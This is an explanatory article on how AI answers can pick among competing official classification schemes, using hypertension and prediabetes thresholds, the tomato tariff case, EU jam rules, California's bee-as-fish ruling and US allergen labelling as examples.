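# Choosing among competing official classification schemes in AI answers

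## What it means for official classifications to compete

Ministries, courts and professional societies have published answers to many questions about what kind of thing something is. Often two of these bodies give different answers, and both are in force. People now put these questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and a model that answers has to use one official list or another, even if the user has never heard of either.

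Suppose someone asks whether a blood pressure of 134/84 is hypertension, the medical term for high blood pressure. The first number is the systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. This reading is hypertension under the current American guideline but not under the European one. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), stage 1 hypertension begins at 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept its threshold at 140/90 and created a separate category that includes 134/84, "elevated BP", for readings of 120–139 systolic or 70–89 diastolic.

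Neither guideline is stricter in every case. A reading of 118/74 is normal under the American guideline but elevated under the European one, because the European "elevated" category starts at a diastolic pressure of 70. Both guidelines use the word "elevated", but in the American one it covers only systolic readings from 120 to 129.

### Scheme, authority, version and category

A classification scheme is a published set of categories with rules for what falls in each. In *Sorting Things Out*, a standard work on the sociology of classification, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a scheme as a set of boxes that people fill to get further work done. They list three properties of an ideal scheme: it sorts by consistent principles, its categories exclude one another, and it has a place for every case. They found no working scheme with all three. The World Health Organization's International Classification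 of Diseases (ICD) has at least four sorting principles by their count, and some lymphoma terms in its tenth revision are a compromise among several earlier schemes.

Official statisticians nonetheless write the second and third properties into their rules. The *Generic Statistical Information Model (GSIM)* (2013), a reference model from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), says that the categories at each level of a scheme must be mutually exclusive and together cover the whole population.

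A category is any class in a scheme, broad or narrow. Stage 1 hypertension is a category within the broader category of hypertension, so a person can belong to both. A disagreement case is one that two schemes in force put in different categories. A reading of 134/84 is a disagreement case on whether the patient has hypertension, but 150/95 is not, because it counts as hypertension under both the American and European schemes.

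An authority is a body that issues or maintains a scheme, or whose use of it binds others. A United Nations glossary of classification terms uses the narrower term "custodian" for the institution that develops, maintains and interprets a scheme, and gives customs agencies and their tariffs as an example. "Authority" also covers a court that applies a tariff it did not write, since importers have to follow the ruling. Institutions determine whether a scheme is in force, and that status implies little about its merit. Bowker and Star write that no law of nature makes the best standard win, and that a standard may win because of better marketing or the equipment people had already bought.

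Schemes also change over time. UNECE counts a revision as a new version if it moves the borders between categories, so that the same case may land in a different category than before. New names or explanatory notes do not count. For example, HealthDay's *New Blood Pressure Guidelines Highlight Lifestyle Changes Tailored Treatment* reports that in 2017 the American societies lowered their threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. That was a new version because it moved 134/84 into hypertension. Their 2025 guideline replaced the 2017 one but kept the same blood pressure criteria, so for this purpose it is only what UNECE calls an update. The 2024 European guideline is a new version because it added a category, although it did not change which readings count as hypertension.

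A version number is not always enough to determine how a scheme classifies something. UNECE does not count added case law as a new version. It also recognises "floating" schemes, whose maintainers may change category boundaries without issuing a new version, so an answer based on one of these schemes requires a date.

### Why "a tomato is a vegetable" needs a scheme

The sentence "a tomato is a vegetable" leaves out the classification scheme, much as "it is three o'clock" leaves out the time zone. The sentence is false under a botanical scheme, which classes the tomato as a fruit, but true under a customs tariff that lists tomatoes with the vegetables. The botanist and the customs officer do not contradict each other, and each could accept the other's statement once the scheme is named. A person can still be plainly wrong within a given scheme, for instance by claiming that a tomato is a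 root in botany.

A dispute about classification differs from a dispute about facts. Two doctors may disagree over whether a patient's blood pressure is really 134 or was raised by nerves in the surgery, and a home monitor can help settle that. They may also disagree about how dangerous 134 is, and they need trials to settle that. The American and European societies could agree on both questions and still classify blood pressure differently. Their treatment targets are in fact close. The American guideline sets a systolic goal below 130 for adults with high blood pressure, and the European one sets a target of 120–129 for most patients on medication.

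Facts bear on where a line *ought* to go, and new trial results are one reason societies revise their guidelines. But a new trial cannot change which category a reading has under a guideline already in force.

Vagueness is a separate problem. A word such as "tall" has borderline cases because nobody has drawn an exact line. The risk from blood pressure is also gradual. In the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Management of Elevated Blood Pressure*, the co-chair Bill McEvoy says the guideline's new title reflects the fact that risk runs along a continuous scale, with no natural break between normal and hypertensive. But both societies drew exact lines across that scale, so 134/84 falls well inside a category under each guideline and is not a borderline case. The person who asked will be helped by an answer that names the guideline, not by further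 analysis of the word "high".

Philosophers have long argued over whether there is one right way to sort things. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, holds that classification is always relative to a purpose, and illustrates this with plants. Carpenters value cedar because it resists rot and, in some kinds, repels moths. In Europe the wood generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, while in the United States much of what carpenters call cedar is botanically a juniper or a cypress. Similarly, the Meyer lemon is a cross between a citron and a mandarin–pomelo hybrid, but in ordinary language it is a lemon. Dupré calls his position promiscuous realism. On this view, there are many ways to divide the world into kinds, and the kinds overlap, but they are real because they reflect properties that things have and so help people predict how those things will behave.

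Dupré says that biologists work with over two dozen concepts of a species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology, physiology or genetics, and he sees no reason why these should always coincide. This is his answer to the objection that the classifications of carpenters and cooks are irrelevant because natural kinds are the kinds of science, and science has a single aim, the truth. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, criticised an earlier statement of Dupré's view. In a reply with the same title, Dupré (1996) granted that biologists might one day converge on a single conception of species, but thought the evidence against this stronger than Wilson allowed. Rivals to promiscuous realism include essentialism, which holds that the members of a kind share an essence, and the cluster kinds view, which holds that they share properties that tend to occur together (Internet Encyclopedia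 of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*).

Official schemes compete whether or not that argument is settled. Even if biologists agreed on one concept of species, customs officers would still charge duty by the tariff. The practical problem is also smaller than Dupré's, because he speaks of countless legitimate ways to sort things, and authorities back only a handful of them.

### Five ways in which schemes coexist

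Official schemes can be in force together for different reasons.

1. Each binds in its own territory. A medicine may be prescription-only in one country and on open sale across the border.
2. Each serves a different purpose, as with the tomato in botany and in the tariff.
3. Two professional manuals are in use side by side. Psychiatrists have both DSM-5-TR, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association, and ICD-11, the current revision of the ICD.
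4. School systems teach different conventions. Some pupils learn that there are six continents and others that there are seven.
5. An old version survives beside its successor. The United Nations glossary notes that there is usually a period in which people may still use the old edition.

The reason determines what one would need to know about the user. For schemes that bind by territory, and mostly for school conventions too, one would need to know the locale, meaning the country or region whose conventions apply to the user. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages, uses "region-conditional" for questions whose answer is fixed within a region but may change across regions. Its examples include voting ages, professional licensing and topics on which national curricula differ. The paper adds that the language of the question cannot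 settle the answer where several countries share a language, as with Spanish, Arabic or English.

A user's location doesn't settle how to classify a tomato, since the same person in the same town may need the botanical answer for homework and the tariff answer for a shipment. When a classification has old and new versions, the right one depends on the date, which may be the date of a document rather than today's. An American medical record from 2016 that gives 134/84 and "no hypertension" was correct when the doctor wrote it. Choosing between two manuals in use at the same time is harder, because both may still apply even when the user's country and the date are known.

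Real cases do not always fit one heading. The two blood pressure guidelines seem to apply to different territories, but a guideline is advice to doctors, not binding law, and a patient in Dublin could easily have read the American one online.

Questions about official classifications belong to a wider group whose answers depend on regional, cultural or national context. *XLQA* (2025), a benchmark for question answering across languages, calls a question locale-sensitive if its correct answer may differ by such context while its meaning stays the same. This includes questions about a "national dish" or the "most famous tower", for which no authority keeps a list. Annotators did not always agree on which questions were locale-sensitive. All three gave the same verdict for 88.3% of the English items and 80.5% of the Arabic ones.

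### Four possible responses

A model that receives the question about 134/84, with no guideline named, can respond in four ways.

- One fixed scheme: it applies the same guideline whoever is asking.
- Several schemes: it gives the answer under each guideline.
- The scheme that fits the user: it picks up a cue, such as the mention of a clinic in Dublin, and applies the European guideline.
- A question back: it asks where the user's doctor practises, or which guideline the user has in mind.

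Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit of chatbot answers about public rules and services, give a slightly different list for prompts that name no country. A model may ask for clarification, compare several countries, answer for one of them, or explain in general terms. A general explanation is possible for a topic such as unemployment insurance, but it leaves a classification question unanswered because the user wanted to know the category. Their list omits fitting the scheme to the user because they had removed every cue to the user's country from their prompts.

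A model's default scheme is the one it uses when the prompt names none. An answer that uses one scheme and names it ("under the American guideline, yes") is a labelled default. If the answer is just "yes", it is an unlabelled default, and the user cannot tell that there was a choice. Bowker and Star observe that classifications are ordinarily invisible and that people tend to notice them when they break down or are contested. They also argue that every category favours some point of view over another, which they consider inescapable but still an ethical choice. If they are right, no default scheme is neutral, and an unlabelled one gives the user a point of view with no chance to question it.

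### Scheme selection error

A model makes a scheme selection error when its answer is correct under the scheme it uses, but that scheme does not fit the user's situation. An example is telling the patient in Dublin, whose doctor follows the European guideline, that 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension. Saying that 134/84 is hypertension *under the European guideline* would be an ordinary factual mistake.

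The closest published term to scheme selection error is Wang and Suresh's "institutional-framework misselection risk", the risk that a fluent and confident answer relies on a national or regional framework that does not match the user's context. They cite a CanadianSME report from the 2026 tax season about accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Their term concerns countries and regions, while scheme selection error also covers the wrong purpose, manual or version.

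A check of factual accuracy can miss this kind of error because the checker usually takes a claim from the answer and looks for a reliable source that supports or contradicts it. The claim "134/84 is stage 1 hypertension" passes because the American College of Cardiology's own announcement supports it, and the checker doesn't have to consider that the patient's doctor is in Dublin. Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. According to the American announcement, 46.7% of US adults have hypertension, and according to the European one, up to 45% of European adults do. An answer that compared these well-sourced figures would suggest that hypertension is about equally common in the two populations, even though the American figure counts people from 130/80 upwards and the European one presumably from 140/90.

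To catch a selection error, a checker needs to know the user's situation as well as the claim. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on locale-aware question answering, uses deliberately ambiguous questions that omit the country. It pairs each question with a target country and its answer, and a contrast country with a different answer. Under its instructions, annotators judge whether each answer is right for its country and whether the correct answer really changes between the two. Without the countries, both answers would be true, and annotators could not mark either as an error. Under the question-writing guidelines in *Location Not Found* (2026), contributors also leave the locale out of the question and list the possible answers for each language.

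A grader that overlooks competing classifications can also reject correct answers. If its answer key comes from the American guideline, it will mark "elevated, but not hypertension" as wrong, even when the user is a patient in Dublin and the model has correctly chosen the classification used there.

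## Checking whether the schemes disagree on the case at hand

Two schemes may differ and still give the same answer about a particular user, as the two blood pressure guidelines do for a reading of 150/95. So it helps to check whether the choice matters before considering which scheme fits the user. The check has four steps.

1. List the schemes in force that have a category for this kind of case.
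2. For each one, note who maintains it, its scope (which people or things it covers), its version and the date of that version.
3. Apply each scheme's rule to the user's case.
4. Compare the resulting categories.

If the schemes give the same category, the answer can state it and seldom needs to mention the scheme. One exception is when the user has to copy the category into a form, because two schemes may have different names for it. If the categories differ, the answer depends on which scheme is used.

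### Three blood sugar readings

Prediabetes is a level of blood sugar above normal but below the range for diabetes. One common test measures fasting glucose, the level after at least eight hours without food. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and many others use millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which gives a number about 18 times smaller.

The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the fasting range for prediabetes at 100–125 mg/dL. This is the 2026 edition, and the association updates the document at least once a year. The corresponding WHO category, "impaired fasting glucose", has a range of 110–125 mg/dL in *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006).

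A report from 2006 may no longer be in force, so its criteria need checking against newer sources. Find-A-Code's *5A40.0 Impaired fasting glucose*, a medical coding site's copy of the January 2026 release of ICD-11, still gives 110–125. WHO's *Classification of diabetes mellitus* (2019) is less help here because its summary table gives criteria for diabetes and gestational diabetes, but none for the category between normal and diabetes. It does update the 2006 report on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. In 2006 WHO considered HbA1c unsuitable for diagnosing diabetes, but by 2019 it listed HbA1c among the recommended tests. Since the 2006 report's glucose range is current but its advice on HbA1c is not, each criterion needs its own version note, rather than one note for the whole authority.

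With both rules confirmed, three readings can go through them.

| Fasting glucose | American Diabetes Association | WHO | Disagreement case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 mg/dL (5.1 mmol/L) | Normal | Normal | No |
| 104 mg/dL (5.8 mmol/L) | Prediabetes | Below impaired fasting glucose | Yes |
| 115 mg/dL (6.4 mmol/L) | Prediabetes | Impaired fasting glucose | No |

Of these readings, the schemes disagree only on 104. Both place readings of 126 and above in the diabetes range, and they differ on fasting glucose only from 100 to 109. Someone who maintains a system can work out that range once and check each new reading against it. The range also matters when testing a model, because its answer about 92 or 115 can't show which scheme it used.

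The difference is deliberate. Both bodies set the threshold at 110 until 2003, when the American association lowered its own to 100, relying on analyses of which fasting level best predicted diabetes over five years. A joint group from WHO and the International Diabetes Federation considered the lower figure at a 2005 meeting in Geneva and rejected it. Studies had found that it would double or triple the number of people in the category, and in data from two populations, the people it added had about a 15% risk of developing diabetes within five years, compared with 30% for those above 110. The group also conceded that any threshold would be "somewhat arbitrary" because risk rises continuously. The 110 threshold is therefore not outdated, and a model should not "correct" either figure to the other.

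### When the case has more to it than one number

Even in the easy case of 92, the classification depends on whether the user is pregnant. The American criteria above cover only people who are not pregnant, and WHO has a separate fasting range for gestational diabetes that begins at 5.1 mmol/L, about 92 mg/dL. If the user is pregnant, the first row of the table does not apply and the check has to start again with the criteria for pregnancy.

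A second test can also change whether the schemes agree. In the two-hour test, a person drinks a glucose solution and a laboratory measures their blood glucose two hours later. Both schemes call a result of 140–199 mg/dL "impaired glucose tolerance", provided that fasting glucose is below the diabetes range. Suppose the person with a fasting reading of 115 also has a two-hour result of 160. Under the American criteria, this person has both impaired fasting glucose and impaired glucose tolerance, and either one is prediabetes. WHO's definition of impaired fasting glucose requires the two-hour result, if there is one, to be below 140, so under WHO the person has only impaired glucose tolerance. The schemes therefore agree if the user asked whether this person is between normal and diabetes, but disagree if the user asked whether the person has impaired fasting glucose.

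Often there is no two-hour result. WHO then considers the person's status uncertain, because a fasting reading of 110–125 cannot rule out impaired glucose tolerance or diabetes. In European data cited in the 2006 report, 64.8% of people with such a reading had impaired fasting glucose alone, 28.6% had impaired glucose tolerance and 6.6% had diabetes. In Asian data, the figures were 45.9%, 35.2% and 18.9%. The same caution applies to a reading of 104. An AI can tell the user that this is below WHO's range for impaired fasting glucose, but one fasting test is not enough to say "WHO would call you normal".

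Glucose is still a fairly simple case because each rule is a range of numbers. Diagnoses of grief and trauma take more work because the schemes must be compared symptom by symptom.

### How far the cut-off moves the count

Many people have fasting glucose readings in the 10 mg/dL band between the two cutoffs. In *Associations of Different Definitions of Prediabetes and Diabetes with All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied several definitions to a nationally representative 2013 survey of Chinese adults, with 143,094 people in the prevalence analysis. On fasting glucose, 26.2% had prediabetes by the American criterion and 8.9% by WHO's. Both figures come from the same blood samples, so the difference is due entirely to the definition.

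By these figures, the schemes disagree on about two in three of the people whom the American fasting criterion puts in prediabetes. For a user in that group, the answer probably depends on which scheme is used. These proportions come from China and may not hold elsewhere.

When the researchers used every test that each scheme accepts, the figures were 36.2% and 16.4%. That gap is less useful for judging the fasting cut-off, because people can also qualify on HbA1c under the American criteria but not under WHO's. Comparisons between countries carry the same risk here as with hypertension. The review *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* warns that mixed criteria make results hard to compare across studies.

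### Crosswalks between schemes

Sometimes the user has a label but no measurement. For example, an American record may list only "prediabetes". Finding the category in the other scheme then requires a crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme's categories to another's. The fasting criteria include an example of each kind of match.

- Exact: both schemes start diabetes at 126, so each category takes in the same readings.
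- Broader: WHO's impaired fasting glucose (110–125) maps to a broader American category (100–125), which contains all of it.
- Narrower: this is the same link read from the American side.
- One-to-many: American fasting prediabetes splits in two under WHO, with readings of 100–109 below the category and 110–125 inside it.

A person with impaired fasting glucose under the WHO criteria always has prediabetes under the American criteria, so the WHO label is enough to assign the American one. Converting from the American label to the WHO one requires the person's fasting glucose reading.

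SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for publishing schemes in a form that computers can read. It has five mapping links: exact, close, broad, narrow and related match. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software may infer that A exactly matches C, so one false exact match can spread errors through a whole set of schemes. Close matches don't permit this inference, so they are safer when an editor is unsure. SKOS has no link for partial overlap, and a link cannot itself include a condition such as "only if the reading is 110 or more". An editor can record WHO's category as a narrow match for the American one, but a program that follows only this link will wrongly put a person with a reading of 104 into WHO's category of impaired fasting glucose.

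The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, combines names and codes from many medical vocabularies. Its editors assign a single concept identifier to names they judge to mean the same thing. The system also records broader, narrower and other relations between concepts, along with the vocabulary that supplied them. A separate file holds mappings between code sets, in which one code may have several targets, each with a rule for when it applies, as a one-to-many match requires. A shared concept identifier is weaker evidence that two categories match, because two authorities can use the same name with different cut-offs, as they do for "impaired fasting glucose".

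Wikidata, the open database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, instead allows conflicting statements to stand side by side. Each statement has an item, a property and a value, and editors can add references to show where the claim comes from. They can also add qualifiers that narrow the claim, for example by naming the criterion used or the date on which a value stopped applying. One qualifier records, in SKOS terms, whether an outside code is an exact, close, broad, narrow or related match for the item. An editor could therefore enter both 100 and 110 as thresholds, each with its authority. But qualifiers are optional, and a program that reads only the values will get both numbers without the reason they differ.

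Names are a poor guide to the type of match. According to Diabetes Voice, WHO does not recognise prediabetes as a formal diagnosis and prefers "intermediate hyperglycaemia". Yet Find-A-Code's *5A40 Intermediate hyperglycaemia*, a copy of the 2024 release of ICD-11, lists "prediabetes" as a term included under that heading. Someone who looks up "prediabetes" for an American patient with a reading of 104 will find code 5A40, even though that reading on its own does not meet WHO's fasting criterion. The listing helps coders find the heading, but it does not mean the two ranges are the same.

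Treating a one-to-many match as an exact one can misclassify people, as a recent change in New Zealand shows. Goodfellow Unit's *National HbA1c thresholds changing* gives the old HbA1c range for prediabetes as 41–49 millimoles per mole and the new one as 42–47, with diabetes now starting at 48. The old category splits into three: 41 is now normal, 42–47 is still prediabetes, and 48 and 49 are in the diabetes range. A database that carries "prediabetes" over unchanged will mislabel people at 41, 48 and 49. Diabetes New Zealand's *HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes is lowering* estimates that about 34,500 more people may meet the criteria for diabetes and that around 200,000 will no longer meet those for prediabetes. The database's users can reclassify everyone if it kept the measurements, but not if it kept only the labels.

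### How the check fails

A model may compare too few schemes. Zhang and colleagues count five sets of cut-offs for prediabetes that major guideline bodies currently recommend. A model that knows only the American and WHO schemes might assume that Canada uses the American cut-offs, but Diabetes Canada's *Screening & Diagnosis Algorithm For Type 2 Diabetes* uses 6.1–6.9 mmol/L for fasting glucose, the same as WHO. It has its own range for HbA1c, 6.0–6.4%, compared with the American 5.7–6.4%. A Canadian with an HbA1c of 5.8% therefore has a result in the prediabetes range under the American scheme but not the Canadian one, and comparing only fasting cut-offs would miss this. The International Diabetes Federation has since recommended a one-hour glucose test, with intermediate hyperglycaemia from 155 mg/dL and diabetes from 209 mg/dL. Fasting and two-hour cut-offs can't classify a one-hour result.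 Searching by the user's test and country is safer than starting from the schemes the model already knows.

A model may use a withdrawn version of a scheme. New Zealand's new HbA1c thresholds took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Research Review's *HbA1c diagnostic thresholds for prediabetes and diabetes have changed in Aotearoa*. A model trained on earlier text may still call an HbA1c of 49 prediabetes there, much as models may still give withdrawn leukaemia categories. The date of the test does not always determine which thresholds apply, because Goodfellow Unit told doctors they could adopt the new ones before July and apply them to historical results. A result from May may therefore properly have a different category today.

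Secondary sources also attribute cut-offs to the wrong authority. The review *Should Prediabetes Be Classified as a Treatable Disease?* correctly gives the American fasting range as 100–125 but, a few lines later, lists 110–125 under the American definitions. In 2024, the European AIDS Clinical Society's page *Type 2 Diabetes* contained the opposite error, giving 100–125 in a table marked "As defined by WHO". A model that retrieves that table will find no disagreement between the WHO and American schemes over a reading of 104. The remedy is to take each cut-off from the body that maintains it or, failing that, from a copy of that body's current text.

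The opposite failure is to report a disagreement that does not affect the case. If a user gives a fasting reading of 115, a model may reply that the classification depends on whether one follows the American Diabetes Association or WHO. The two bodies do use different cut-offs, but 115 is above both, and the reply leaves the user thinking that the result is in dispute. A model can make the same mistake with the different names if it treats "prediabetes" and "impaired fasting glucose" as conflicting classifications of that reading.

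## Using the user's purpose: foods in botany, customs and labelling law

Two schemes can be in force in the same place for different purposes, as with the tomato. The right scheme then depends on what the user will do with the answer, and knowing where they live doesn't help.

### A tomato at the port of New York

In the spring of 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes into New York from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on "vegetables, in their natural state" but let in "fruits, green, ripe or dried" free. Edward Hedden, the collector at the port, charged the duty. The importers paid under protest and sued in 1887 to get their money back. The case, Nix v. Hedden, reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for the collector in May 1893.

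Both sides relied on dictionaries. The importers' lawyer read out definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables", then asked two men with thirty years in the produce business whether the words had any special meaning in trade. Neither knew of one. He then read the definition of "tomato". The collector's lawyer responded by reading the definitions of "pea", "egg plant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper", presumably because people call these vegetables even though they too contain seeds. The importers' side then read seven more, from "potato" to "bean", and neither side offered any other evidence.

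Justice Horace Gray, writing for the Court, reasoned that without a special trade meaning the words must have their ordinary one. Judges could rely on their own knowledge of ordinary English and use dictionaries only as an aid to memory. Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But the people who sell and eat them call them all vegetables. They grow in kitchen gardens, and people usually eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, "and not, like fruits generally, as dessert". The dictionaries defined fruit as a part of a plant, but the question was how to class tomatoes as food, or "considered as provisions".

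The Court had already decided a similar dispute about beans, Robertson v. Salomon, which *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Whether the Tomato is Fruit or Vegetable* (2012) dates to 1889. Gray quoted from that opinion, in which the Court reasoned that beans are seeds "in the language of botany or natural history", but so are walnuts, and neither is a seed in commerce or common speech. The Court considered beans vegetables when used as food.

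The tomato ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Hedden*, interprets two words in one statute. It did not make tomatoes vegetables for every legal purpose, and an importer today can't rely on it to work out what duty to pay. Its reasoning has remained useful for longer. The legal database Counsel Stack lists 111 cases that cite the ruling, most of them presumably about other subjects.

### Carrots as fruit and bees as fish

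The Court relied on ordinary speech because "fruit" had no special meaning in the tariff or the trade. Legislators can also define a word themselves, and their definition may differ greatly from ordinary usage.

The European Union's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001) sets rules for selling jam, jelly and marmalade. It reserves the name "jam" for a gelled mixture of sugars, water and the pulp or purée of fruit. An annex adds that tomatoes, rhubarb stalks, carrots, sweet potatoes, cucumbers, pumpkins, melons and watermelons count as fruit "for the purposes of this Directive". Without that line, a producer could not sell carrot jam as "jam". The preamble doesn't explain why carrots are included. The directive's general aims are to let these products move freely between member states and to prevent unfair competition that could mislead consumers.

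The definition doesn't apply to a bag of carrots at a greengrocer's, and the directive doesn't even cover jam intended for making pastries or biscuits. Where the directive does apply, the definition affects both the recipe and the label, which must give the grams of fruit per 100 grams of jam. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024) raised the general minimum from 350 to 450 grams of fruit per kilogram of jam but did not change the list of foods that count as fruit. Member states had to apply the new minimum from 14 June 2026. A model that still gives 350 is using an old version of the directive, although shops may sell remaining jars that producers labelled before that date.

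The same amendment also brought the legal meaning of "marmalade" closer to ordinary speech. EU law had reserved the word for citrus products, but speakers of several EU languages use it for other jams too. Each member state may now let producers sell other jams as "marmalade" on its own territory, and the citrus product becomes "citrus marmalade" across the Union. Whether strawberry jam counts as "marmalade" therefore depends on the country as well as the user's purpose.

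California has an even broader definition of "fish". In 1969, legislators added invertebrates and amphibians to the definition in the state's Fish and Game Code, which state agencies said at the time would help them regulate the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins and sponges. The definition later mattered for bees because the California Endangered Species Act protects birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants but doesn't mention insects. In 2019, the state's Fish and Game Commission accepted a petition to protect four species of bumblebee, and farming groups sued. The trial court agreed with the farmers and refused to make the "counterintuitive mental leap" of protecting bees as fish, according to Perkins Coie's *California Court Rules Bees Can Be Listed Under California Endangered Species Act*.

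The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022). The court held that the code's definition of fish applies to the Act and that "invertebrate" in that definition includes land animals. It conceded that the definition was ambiguous, but had to read the Act liberally and found support in the legislative history. For example, the Commission had listed the Trinity bristle snail, a land animal, as rare in 1980. The law then in force protected only birds, mammals, fish, amphibians and reptiles, so the snail could qualify only as a fish.

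Some of the history also supported the farmers. In 1980, a state office blocked the listing of several butterflies because it did not consider insects to be fish. In 1984, the state Senate removed the word "invertebrate" from the bill that became the Act, which, according to a committee analysis, excluded all invertebrates. But the state's wildlife department considered the deletion minor, and had argued earlier that year that the definition of fish already covered invertebrates.

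The ruling let the Commission consider the four bumblebees for listing. It did not classify bees as fish for any wider purpose, and the code's definitions do not apply where the context requires otherwise. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case. Ag Alert's *State Supreme Court rejects review of bumblebee status* quotes the chief justice's warning against misreading that decision as an "affirmative determination by this court that under the law, bumble bees are fish".

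Briscoe Law's *Bumblebees Are “Fish,” California Court Rules. Next, Pigs Fly?* quotes the appeal court's general rule that words take their ordinary meaning unless legislators have supplied a technical definition. Together with the tomato case, this suggests that a model interpreting a category in a statute, at least an American one, should look first for a definition in the statute, then for an established trade meaning, and then to common speech. Scientific usage matters only if one of these adopts it.

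### The objection that botany gives the real answer

A biologist might object that a tomato is a fruit, whatever its legal classification. Macmillan's *What is a fruit?*, a page from a biology textbook, defines a fruit as a structure that aids in dispersing seeds, and vegetables as edible parts that develop from a plant's non-reproductive structures. It calls the tomato dispute "a bizarre legal case", and by its definitions the importers were right that a tomato is a fruit.

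But the same definitions would also have let in peas, beans, cucumbers and squashes free of duty, leaving the vegetable tax to cover mostly roots, stems and leaves. It's hard to believe Congress meant this. Gray did not dispute the botany, but he held that it didn't answer a question about a tax on food.

The categories are not arbitrary either. They depend on a fact about the plant, whether part of it contains seeds, and a fact about people, whether they eat that part with meat or for dessert. Both facts are useful to know, much as Dupré argued about the carpenter's cedar. The 2012 history of the case therefore goes too far in claiming that the divide between fruit and vegetables exists "only in our minds, not in nature".

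The objection is stronger against the carrot and the bee. Neither botanists nor cooks class carrots as fruit. The EU decided to treat them as fruit for one purpose, and it seems fair to call that a fiction. It still determines what a producer may print on a jar, so someone who relied on botany would get the rules for carrot jam wrong. The objection does show why an answer based on such a definition has to name its source, since saying that carrots are fruit without mentioning the EU jam rules would mislead almost anyone.

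### Allergies, where the wrong scheme can injure

Using the wrong scheme for jam or customs may cost the user money, but with a food allergy the mistake could seriously hurt someone. Suppose a user is cooking for a guest with a nut allergy and asks whether peanuts are nuts. "No, they're legumes" is botanically correct and would suit a biology quiz, but here it is a scheme selection error that could lead the user to serve the guest peanut sauce.

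American labelling law sorts these foods differently. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine major food allergens: milk, egg, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, wheat, peanuts, soybeans and sesame. Peanuts are listed separately from tree nuts, so a product free of tree nuts can still contain peanuts.

On 6 January 2025, in the fifth edition of its allergen guidance, FDA stopped counting coconut and eleven other foods as tree nuts. The others are beech nut, butternut, chestnut, chinquapin, cola nut, ginkgo nut, hickory nut, lychee nut, palm nut, pili nut and shea nut. FDA said that a "robust body of scientific evidence" supported only the nuts it kept. According to the National Law Review, these are almonds, Brazil nuts, cashews, hazelnuts, macadamias, pecans, pine nuts, pistachios and several kinds of walnut.

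A model may well still answer that coconut is an allergen for labelling purposes, since FDA Law Blog's *To Be or Coco-Not To Be* (2025) notes that FDA had treated it as one for more than a decade. The guidance that changed this also widened "milk" to include milk from goats, sheep and other ruminants, and "eggs" to include those of ducks, geese and quail.

For someone with a coconut allergy, the change makes labels harder to use. Many American labels have a "Contains" statement that names the major allergens, and manufacturers should no longer put coconut there. They must still name it in the ingredients list, with exceptions such as natural coconut flavouring, which may appear only as "natural flavor". Factories also no longer have to treat coconut as a major allergen in their controls, including those that keep traces of one food out of another. FDA expects some packages to keep declaring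 coconut for a few years, so two products that both contain it may have different "Contains" statements.

None of this changes what a person is allergic to. FDA's list determines what manufacturers must declare and control, and it is based on evidence about allergies in general, so an individual may react to a food that is not on the list or tolerate one that is. In its reply to a query from Penn State Food Safety (*Coconut No Longer Considered an Allergen Requiring Labeling*, 2025), FDA limited its statement about coconut to allergen labelling. A model is using a labelling rule to answer a medical question if it concludes that "coconut is no longer a tree nut, so it's safe for your son."

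The same problem arises with foods outside the listed categories. Mussels and oysters are molluscs, not crustaceans, so "crustacean shellfish" does not include them. Someone allergic to mussels can't assume a product is safe just because its "Contains" statement doesn't mention shellfish.

What a person can safely eat depends on their allergy, the ingredients and the risk of traces from other foods. A helpful answer about the dinner guest would be: "I wouldn't serve peanuts unless your guest confirms they're safe. They're botanically legumes, but people often say 'nut allergy' when they mean peanuts." For a packaged food, the model should tell the user which ingredient names to look for and suggest asking the manufacturer about traces. If the user doesn't know which foods the person must avoid, the model should suggest asking that person or their doctor.

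### Reading the purpose from a prompt

A model can infer the purpose from what the user will do with the answer and what would go wrong if the category were unsuitable. The prompt often contains enough clues.

| Purpose | Typical clues | What the answer should rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | A recipe, a menu, a course | How cooks and diners use the word |
| Homework | A school subject, a worksheet, an exam | The definition used in the course |
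| Import | Duty, a shipment, a tariff code | The current tariff of the importing country |
| Labelling | A product name, a jar, plans to sell | The product rules where it will be on sale |
| Allergy | A reaction, a guest or child, the word "safe" | The person's allergy and the actual ingredients |

The intended use matters more than the topic. A user who asks, "My biology teacher has a nut allergy. Can I bring her peanut brittle?" mentions biology, but a botanical answer could be dangerous. A pupil asking for homework help may be studying nutrition rather than botany, and that course may count tomatoes as vegetables.

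Earlier messages can help too. If a user has been asking about customs paperwork and then asks whether tomatoes are fruit, the question is probably still about customs. The same is true if the user asks it in a tool built for customs brokers.

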